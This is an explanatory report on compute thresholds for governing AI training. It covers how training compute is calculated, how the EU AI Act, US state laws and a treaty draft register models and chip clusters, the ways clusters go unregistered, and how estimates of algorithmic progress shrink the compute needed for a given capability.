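# Unregistered AI training clusters: falling compute thresholds and the incentive to join a verification regime

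## Training compute, chip clusters and the three kinds of threshold

An unregistered AI training cluster is a group of AI chips that could train an advanced AI model but does not appear in the records of the authority that oversees such training. These clusters matter because governments and treaty drafters have tied many of their rules on advanced AI to computing power, or "compute". A developer who trains a model with more than a set amount of compute must report the model, test it or, under the stricter proposals, ask permission first. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach any given ability, so a rule aimed at that ability must cover smaller clusters, which more people own and authorities find harder to detect. How many chips stay unregistered depends partly on technology and partly on incentives. An owner or a state may accept a verification regime (the declarations,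 inspections and technical checks by which one party confirms that another keeps to agreed rules) for the benefits of membership as well as from fear of penalties.

### What compute measures

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into a prediction. In training, a computer runs the model on a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The first and usually largest stage is pre-training, which uses broad data. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance with fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*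 points out that a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use far more compute on inference than its developer used on training.

The unit for all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on a computer. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with hardware speed, which engineers measure in operations per second (FLOP/s). The same article compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, hardware speed is the reading on the speedometer.

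Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second on numbers stored in 16 bits. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, bases the conversion on 8-bit speed, while this report uses 16-bit speed. The two methods can give slightly different counts of the same hardware if it includes chips that don't also double their speed at 8 bits.

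*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. In practice, developers keep the chips close together because communication over distance reduces efficiency. Sizes vary enormously. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, spread over many sites. Sixteen H100s, a quantity used later in this report, cost around $500,000 in 2025.

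### From chips to training compute

One formula connects the hardware to the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a figure of 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP for a week's work by one Nvidia A100, an older chip with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second. This simple example leaves out utilisation, and at 40% the figure would be about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

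The calculations below assume that chips run at 40% of their peak speed. This is a working assumption, not a measured average, and readers who prefer another value can scale the results in proportion. At that rate, a single H100 sustains about 396 trillion operations a second, or about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Multiplying by the number of chips gives a cluster's annual total.

| Cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
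|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The table assumes that a developer can use every cluster at the same efficiency, which overstates the performance of the largest ones, and it covers a single uninterrupted run. Other reasonable assumptions would change its figures by a factor of two or three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which it calls realistic but optimistic. Under these assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. This is 2.5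 times as fast as in the table, because the arithmetic contributes a factor of 2 and the utilisation a factor of 1.25.

There is also no agreed standard for which operations belong in the total. Most published estimates count only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts post-training and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out, partly because it usually added only about 1% to pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Those shares date from 2024, and the case for leaving post-training out would be weaker if they have since risen.

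### Why regulators count compute

An authority overseeing the development of advanced AI could monitor the data, algorithms, skilled people or chips that go into it. Sastry and colleagues compare the four and find chips the most governable. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, owners can keep others from using them, and only one party can use a chip at a time. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. Chips also have specifications that an outsider can check, while a research team's talent has nothing comparable.

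Frontier developers need large clusters of chips, and large clusters are visible. A standard server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling or storage. A cluster that size is an industrial site, with permits and a grid connection. Sixteen H100s, by contrast, fit in two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts. The argument that clusters are visible therefore applies to large ones and weakens steadily as they shrink.

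The supply chain also helps, because few firms can make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three firms produce the high-speed memory these chips require and that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. With the cooperation of a handful of companies, an authority could track each new chip from the factory. Outsiders can use sales and company accounts to make a fairly accurate count of the chips sold, but not to locate them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of chips by the end of 2025.

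Compute thresholds are useful only if compute is related to what a model can do, and the relationship is real but loose. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase compute, data and the number of parameters together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The usual reply is that an all-or-nothing outcome is often what matters, such as whether a car crashes. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these links is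 tight.

A major practical advantage of a training compute threshold is that developers can calculate a run's compute before it begins, from the size of the model and the amount of data. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but settle for compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

Sara Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, warned in 2024 that they might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler answer that developers cannot simply cut compute and keep the same capability, and that better algorithms change the relationship between compute and capability gradually, through natural progress rather than evasion. This seems to answer the objection that compute is easy to game. It is a weaker answer to Hooker, because a model that falls below the threshold through honest progress escapes the rule just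 as fully as one kept there on purpose.

### Three thresholds that come apart

Rules and proposals use three kinds of threshold, and the differences between them carry much of what follows.

A run threshold is an amount of total training compute above which a developer must report a training run, obtain approval for it or stop it. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is an example. A cluster threshold is an amount of chip capacity above which the owner must register the chips, whatever they are used for. The draft from Scher and colleagues sets this at 16 H100e. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to give serious help with a weapon, at which duties begin. Run thresholds are based on total computation, cluster thresholds on the rate of computation and capability thresholds on test results, so there is no reason to expect a developer to cross all three at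 once.

Sixteen H100s running for three weeks pass a run threshold of 10^22 FLOP but do not exceed a cluster threshold of 16 H100e. A data centre with 100,000 H100s exceeds that cluster threshold by a factor of more than 6,000, even if it only answers customers' questions and hosts no training runs. Using chips for something other than final training runs is common. Epoch AI estimates that inference took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and that in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

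Training compute and cluster size are imperfect measures of a model's capability. Some models pose little danger despite the large amount of compute used to train them, and others, especially specialised ones, are dangerous even though they took little. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, allowed for this by setting the training-run threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one. Post-training widens the gap between compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, although it had usually cost only a small fraction of the original run. Anyone who obtains a copy of a finished model also has its capabilities without having trained anything.

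Heim and Koessler therefore want the thresholds applied in sequence. The run threshold is a first filter, which picks out the few models that deserve a closer look without burdening other developers. Evaluators then test those models against capability thresholds, and the results decide which safeguards the developer must adopt. The scheme is sensible, but evaluators won't test a dangerous model that falls below the run threshold unless some other rule covers it.

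### Why a rule on runs needs a record of clusters

Sastry and colleagues observe that the law can punish a forbidden training run only if somebody in the legal system knows that it happened. The authority can learn of a run from the developer, from the company that rents out the chips, or from its own checks on the site. The developer's declaration itself needs checking, and the authority can use the other two sources only if it knows which machines exist and who controls them. It therefore cannot check a run on machines it does not know about.

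When the authority knows of a cluster, it can settle many cases by arithmetic alone. A registered cluster of 1,000 H100s, for example, would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations if it worked for a whole year at full peak speed, using the faster 8-bit arithmetic. No run confined to that cluster could cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP within the year, so inspectors can leave it alone without seeing any code. For 100,000 H100s, the same calculation gives about 6 × 10^27 operations, and registration alone isn't enough. The authority must find out what the chips are doing, because a run over the threshold would occupy them for only a month or so.

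The formula also shows how far down the register must go. Solved for the hardware, it reads:

number of chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

To know of every cluster that could complete a forbidden run within a year, an authority must record clusters above a size that depends on the run threshold. At 40% utilisation, that size is about 8,000 H100s for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, 800 for 10^25 and 80 for 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose their two limits together on this basis. Their treaty would forbid a run of 10^24 FLOP and allow no more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities, which would make such a run too slow to be practical there.

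Koopmanschap and Barten state the general rule that wherever there is enough capacity to break an agreement, that capacity must be under control. But the amount that counts as enough can change. A register that is complete for training runs of 10^26 FLOP can leave out every cluster of 800 chips, which is fine as long as 10^26 is the right threshold. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, the same register may no longer include every cluster that could produce it.

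## What makes a cluster unregistered

AI chips are unregistered compute if they are missing from the register of the authority that oversees AI training or from the records of an international agreement. A company's 5,000 chips may appear in its own accounts, the manufacturer's sales ledger and a foreign intelligence service's files and still be unregistered. Unregistered compute is also called dark compute, though it doesn't have to be secret. If a firm announces a data centre with 100,000 chips in a country that keeps no register, those chips are unregistered even though their location is public.

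The definition applies to individual chips, so an operator that declares 60 of the 100 chips at a site has 40 unregistered chips, even though the site is registered. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, each member state would list the location, type and quantity of the chips in its larger clusters, along with any serial numbers it has and a description of the network links. It would update the list at least every 90 days.

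### Five cases

The simplest case is a cluster below the threshold. Under a rule that registers sets of more than 16 H100e, a laboratory with one server of eight H100s can lawfully leave it unregistered. If the authority later lowers the threshold to four H100e, the laboratory is in breach until it registers, even though it has not bought or moved any chips.

A cluster is unregistered if a rule requires its operator to register it and the operator has not done so. Some of these operators are hiding something, while others are late or have misread the rule. The treaty draft gives each state 120 days to compile its register. Gaps that remain after the deadline could result from either delay or deception.

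When chips are diverted across a border, the exporting state's record of them is wrong rather than blank. If the state licensed a sale to one country and the chips ended up in another, its record still gives the address they have left. The receiving country may have a complete list of the same chips and regard them as lawful property.

Some clusters are unregistered because the rule exempts them. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The provision's text, as reproduced in *Article 2* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also limits the exemption with the word "exclusively", so a system that an army shares with a civilian ministry does not clearly qualify. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, adds that national security and public security are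 hard to tell apart in practice. The treaty draft's article on chips contains no military exception, and including one would be hard, since rival states would worry most about each other's military sites.

In the remaining case, the chips are on the register, but the operator uses them for a training run that it should have reported and didn't. Strictly speaking, the compute is registered and only the run is missing, so a more complete register of chips would not help. The authority needs what Scher and colleagues call chip-use verification, meaning methods that show what kind of work particular chips are doing. The case still belongs with the others because the authority again fails to learn of a model that the rule was meant to catch, and counting only missing chips would overlook that failure.

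The cases can overlap. Diverted chips that arrive in a country with its own register, and stay off it, are undeclared there as well.

### What the law records now

Four recent laws, one European and three American, attach duties to large training runs. In the EU, the heaviest duties on general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Authorities presume that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this class, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total (European Commission, *Article 51*, official text as of 27 July 2026).

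The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. A developer that has planned a run above 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. It can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission keeps a public list of the models in this class.

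The Commission can also add a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This partly addresses the worry that better training methods will bring dangerous models below a fixed threshold, even if no one is trying to evade it. But someone has to notice the model first, and the Commission would normally learn of it through a notification from the provider, which would have to recognise that its own model is highly capable.

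The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, order a provider to withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers. The Act applies to those who put models on the EU market or into use there, and does not cover research before release.

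California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a higher threshold. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer and must publish a short report when releasing it. A "large" frontier developer, whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of such models.

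New York's RAISE Act comes closest to a register. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment's text, from the New York State Senate, uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 and $500 million. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement, and renew it every two years, to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish the names of those who have filed. The statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people. It does not cover chips or data centres, although the office may consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency.

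Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the law the same starting date as New York's, though many of its duties begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, and that Illinois adds a compulsory audit by an independent third party. The definition of catastrophic risk in the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, opens with the same words as California's. Illinois, too, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, which goes to the state's emergency management agency, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

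None of these four laws requires anyone to register a cluster. The authorities will hold lists of models and developers, along with reports of incidents and risks, but no list of clusters. Every AI cluster in Europe and the United States is therefore unregistered under these laws, including the largest and most famous ones, and their owners don't violate the laws by leaving them unregistered.

None of the four legislatures has lowered a run threshold either. The EU has kept the figure it adopted in 2024, and the American states have kept 10^26. New York's amendment also removed a provision aimed at cheaper models. According to a client alert on JD Supra, the original Act covered models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The compute for such a model needed to cost only $5 million. The amended definition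 keeps only the 10^26 test. It also drops the condition that an ordinary frontier model must have cost more than $100 million in compute, which widens the Act to include cheaper runs above 10^26.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. A company with modest revenue can now train a model above 10^26 FLOP and stay off New York's published list.

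The laws allow the thresholds to change, though not necessarily downwards. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models "at the frontier". If leading developers use more compute every year, that instruction points to a higher threshold, but a regulator concerned with a fixed dangerous capability would want a lower one as methods improve. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may be necessary if they do.

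### An American rule on clusters, 2023–2025

The United States briefly had a reporting duty for clusters. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the first living example of a compute threshold. Developers had to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The lawyer Zach Harned writes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a separate hardware duty applied to a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second and internal network links of 100 gigabits a second. At 16-bit precision, that computing capacity is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

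This cluster threshold was too high to help check compliance with the run threshold. About 8,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a register of every cluster able to do that would have needed a threshold less than a tenth of the order's. A data centre just below the order's cluster threshold could have finished the same run in about a month. The developer would still have had to report the model, but the government could not have used its list of clusters to check whether the developer had done so.

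In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same figures for speed and bandwidth but without the condition that the chips be in a single data centre. The governor vetoed the bill. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report clusters.

### The thresholds in the treaty draft

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states', and crossing those thresholds only triggers duties. A state would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to the agreement's technical body in advance, hand over the training code, and give supervised access to the data. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be free of oversight.

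The draft is inconsistent about the middle band. Its operative text requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while the commentary describes only a duty to report. The difference matters to a university or company planning a run of that size, because a report takes some paperwork but inspectors can refuse approval.

Scher and colleagues set the limit for training at 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly below the compute behind models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expected models below the limit to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. A separate ban covers post-training above 10^23 FLOP, chiefly to limit changes to existing models. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many had openly released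 parameters. States can't prevent people from using these open models, but they could prevent large modifications.

The cluster threshold of 16 H100e had to be high enough that ordinary people would not cross it by accident and low enough to rule out dangerous training on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues concede that enforcing it would probably be challenging, but say it might still have to fall, for example to 8 H100e. They suggest states could begin with the largest sites, dealing with those above 100,000 H100e in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty.

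The director of the technical body could change the run thresholds or the cluster threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. California's annual recommendations, by contrast, go to a legislature that can ignore them. A rule that must keep up with improving algorithms needs something closer to the draft's procedure, although this would let one official put thousands of owners in breach immediately.

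| Rule | Position in October 2026 | Run threshold | What the authority records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Models |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Risk summaries and incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | 10^26 | Large developers, risk summaries and incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Closely follows California and New York | Large developers and incidents |
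| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 | Models, and clusters from 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^22 for oversight, 10^24 for the ban | Runs, and sets of more than 16 H100e |

The draft and the executive order set different cluster thresholds because they have different purposes. The order gave the government information about the largest American sites, while the draft is meant to make a forbidden training run impractical anywhere.

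### What counts as one cluster

A cluster threshold needs a rule for adding chips together. The executive order used the data centre as its unit, which is easy to apply but makes the result depend on how the owner spreads its chips over buildings. In the treaty draft, chips belong to one networked cluster if they meet any of three tests:

- they are in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits a second;
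- their operator has networked them to work on a task together.

Scher and colleagues give three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, as an example of a cluster above the threshold. The servers total 24 H100e and count together whether or not they exchange data. Read literally, the draft also applies regardless of who owns them. If three companies each rent space for one such server in the same commercial data centre, the state must declare the three servers as a cluster, although no company exceeds 16 H100e by itself. The draft places this duty on the state, which avoids the question of which company is responsible.

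The bandwidth test separates data centres from homes and offices, few of which have connections that reach 25 gigabits a second. People who own a few chips each therefore do not become a cluster just because they are all online. The joint-use test is the broadest of the three and the hardest to apply, because an inspector cannot learn what chips are doing by measuring the cable between them.

Separate sites can train a model together, so a definition based on location alone would be incomplete. Harned cites DiPaCo, a Google project, as one sign of progress in such distributed training. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by a member of MIRI, the institute behind the treaty draft, uses a simulator to extrapolate from published experiments to scales nobody had yet attempted. As of April 2026, openly documented experiments were still well short of the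 scale that worries the draft's supporters, and estimates of what distributed training could achieve at that scale rested on extrapolation.

The same post also proposes a memory limit. The registration duty would cover any set of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, at 80 gigabytes each, so the memory limit is the stricter one for chips with more memory relative to their speed than an H100. For example, nine chips with an H100's speed and twice its memory amount to only 9 H100e, but a state would have to declare them because they hold 1,440 gigabytes.

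The amendment therefore lowers the cluster threshold for some hardware without changing the number 16. Counts of unregistered chips under the November 2025 and April 2026 definitions would also differ, even if no chips had moved in between.

### Hard cases

The treaty draft covers "any set of AI chips" above the limit, connected or not, so unused chips in a warehouse count as a cluster. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. This seems right for a register meant to show what an owner could do, because a record of only the chips in use would miss a stockpile that could be running within weeks.

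A rented cluster has an owner and a user, who may appear in different records. Suppose a start-up rents 2,000 H100s from a cloud company for a month. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 2 × 10^24 operations. If the cloud company has declared its data centre under the treaty draft, the chips are registered, whoever rents them. But a single training run of that size would be twice the draft's limit, so the start-up would be using a declared cluster for an undeclared and forbidden run. The same run reaches only a fifth of the AI Act's threshold, so the Commission would not normally be told about it. New York's list would not include the start-up either. It is therefore better to ask about the chips and the run separately than to ask whether the cluster is registered.

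An exemption can become more important as the compute threshold falls. New York's Act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. These exemptions make almost no difference at present, because a university with 500 H100s would need about 16 years to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. If New York lowered its threshold to 10^24 FLOP and kept the exemptions, the same machine could pass the threshold in two months and the university would still have no duty to report. The treaty draft has no general exemption for universities, so a state would have to declare the machine like any other set of chips above 16 H100e.

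Suppose one state keeps a full inventory of the chips at a military site and a rival has satellite images of the building, but the treaty organisation to which both belong has no entry for it. The chips are registered with the first state but unregistered under the treaty. The rival's knowledge doesn't change that, because knowing about a cluster doesn't put it on the treaty organisation's register. Whether the cluster is also undeclared depends on the treaty's terms. Under a treaty with a military exemption, the first state has complied, so the rival has reason to be alarmed but no grounds for complaint. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the first state is in breach, and the rival can seek a challenge inspection.

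## Why the same capability needs less compute each year

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. A single yearly factor, g, expresses its speed. If a capability takes C0 operations when a developer first reaches it, then t years later it takes:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Published central estimates of g range from about 3 to 60. Because the factor compounds, the requirement after two years is 400 times lower at g = 60 than at g = 3.

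| g | Time for the requirement to halve | Time for it to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 2 years |
| 16 | 3 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 1.1 years |

The last column covers the distance between California's threshold and the limit in the treaty draft.

The cost of training a given capability falls faster than the compute it needs, because chips improve too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. At g = 3, the cost of a fixed capability would therefore fall by a factor of about 4 a year. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper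 chips let more people afford a run of a given size, but they don't change which runs a threshold covers, because run thresholds are set in operations.

### Where the savings come from

Some savings come from better architectures, the ways neural networks arrange their calculations. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, compares all the words in a passage with one another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that, at 2017 compute levels, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same performance.

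Training recipes have also improved. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found in their "Chinchilla" study that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that this correction cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four for the largest models.

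Better data may matter more than better model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared advances in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with advances in public datasets over roughly the same years. The early dataset held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later one drew on the whole web, and its makers filtered it with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. Taken at face value, the result attributes most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 to data, though Patel and Han call that interpretation naive.

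Distillation also saves compute, because a small model can learn from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute. Most estimates count only the compute used to train the small model and leave out the large amount that went into the stronger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho, points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without raising the highest capability anyone can reach.

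The last source of savings moves compute from training to use. "Reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that this gave early reasoning models roughly a tenfold saving in training compute on science and mathematics tests. Each answer then takes more compute, which a threshold on training runs does not count.

### How researchers have estimated g

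Ho and Besiroglu's team produced the figure that most later work starts from. They gathered about 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, for which they knew the date, the size, the amount of training data and the prediction error on standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law:

prediction error = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the models. They then assumed that better methods make N and D worth a fixed percentage more each year, so a 2023 model performs like a larger 2013 model trained on more data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the rate at which the compute requirement falls. The requirement halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which corresponds to a g of about 2.8, with a range from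 1.8 to 5.3.

This figure is now historical, since it covers progress only up to 2023. It also leaves out post-training, and its interval was probably too narrow. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho concedes that his model wrongly assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. He cites an argument by another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that this assumption could have made the estimate much too high or much too low, with true growth perhaps as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with newer data kept the central value of 3 but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

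Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with a broader measure of capability. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, usually become too easy within a few years, which makes old and new models hard to compare. The team combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. They then described each model with a simple equation:

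capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the gain from adding compute while the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k uses three families of Meta's Llama models because Meta trained each family at several sizes with one recipe. The average k across the families was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's rise through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

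The weak point is k, which is estimated from 12 models. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a g of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20. Ho and Denain's team distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to drop it. Across the three families, their range for g runs from 1, which would mean methods are not improving at all, to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the main estimates and uses a more direct method. It takes a score on an index of ten benchmarks and lists each model that reached the score with less training compute than any model before it. A line through those models shows how fast the compute requirement fell. Repeating this for a series of scores, with models from 2023 to 2025, gives a median g of 16 and a weighted average of about 60.

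The median deserves more trust than the average, because the results for individual scores range from 2 to 30,000, and removing the highest one lowers the average to about 25. That result comes from a trend line that begins with Grok 3, a model that took an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score band about a week later with far less compute, but nobody had improved the methods that much in a week. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one reader objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both widely thought inefficient, were driving the result. Rerunning the analysis without those two models lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. Overall, MIRI judged g to be about 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

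Two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba support a rate of this order. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold fall in 7.5 months equals a 40-fold fall over a year. But this is a single pair, chosen partly because both models were unusually efficient when they appeared. The newer model also uses so many more words per answer that it costs more to run.

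DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. In the post, MIRI also predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The reader who had criticised the method predicted 3 × 10^23, which implies a g of about 13. Although they disagreed about how reliable the analysis was, both expected much faster progress than the older estimate of g = 3.

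### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap arises because the two sources measure different things. The Rosetta Stone paper's main estimate is of how much improved methods add to what the leading developers can do. The MIRI post measures how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Catching up is usually easier because followers know that the goal is attainable, may have read how the leader got there, and can often use the leader's model to produce training data.

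The two teams treat distilled models in opposite ways. Ho and Denain's team excluded them where it could identify them, because the compute of the final run understates the total compute needed to make such a model. MIRI replies that developers will use existing models to train new ones by default, so leaving out distilled models would understate how fast a capability spreads. MIRI's choice is better for a regulator who wants to know when a smaller cluster will be enough to reach a given capability, provided that people with small clusters can access the outputs of stronger models. Distillation would save less compute if a treaty stopped the training of stronger models or developers restricted access to them.

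The measured saving also depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. If the target is hard, early models might have needed almost unlimited compute, so better methods appear to account for nearly all the progress. Recent benchmarks also favour recent models, because developers now train for the kinds of task these tests contain, such as using software tools, which almost nobody did two years earlier. Some of the measured saving may therefore come from better preparation for the test.

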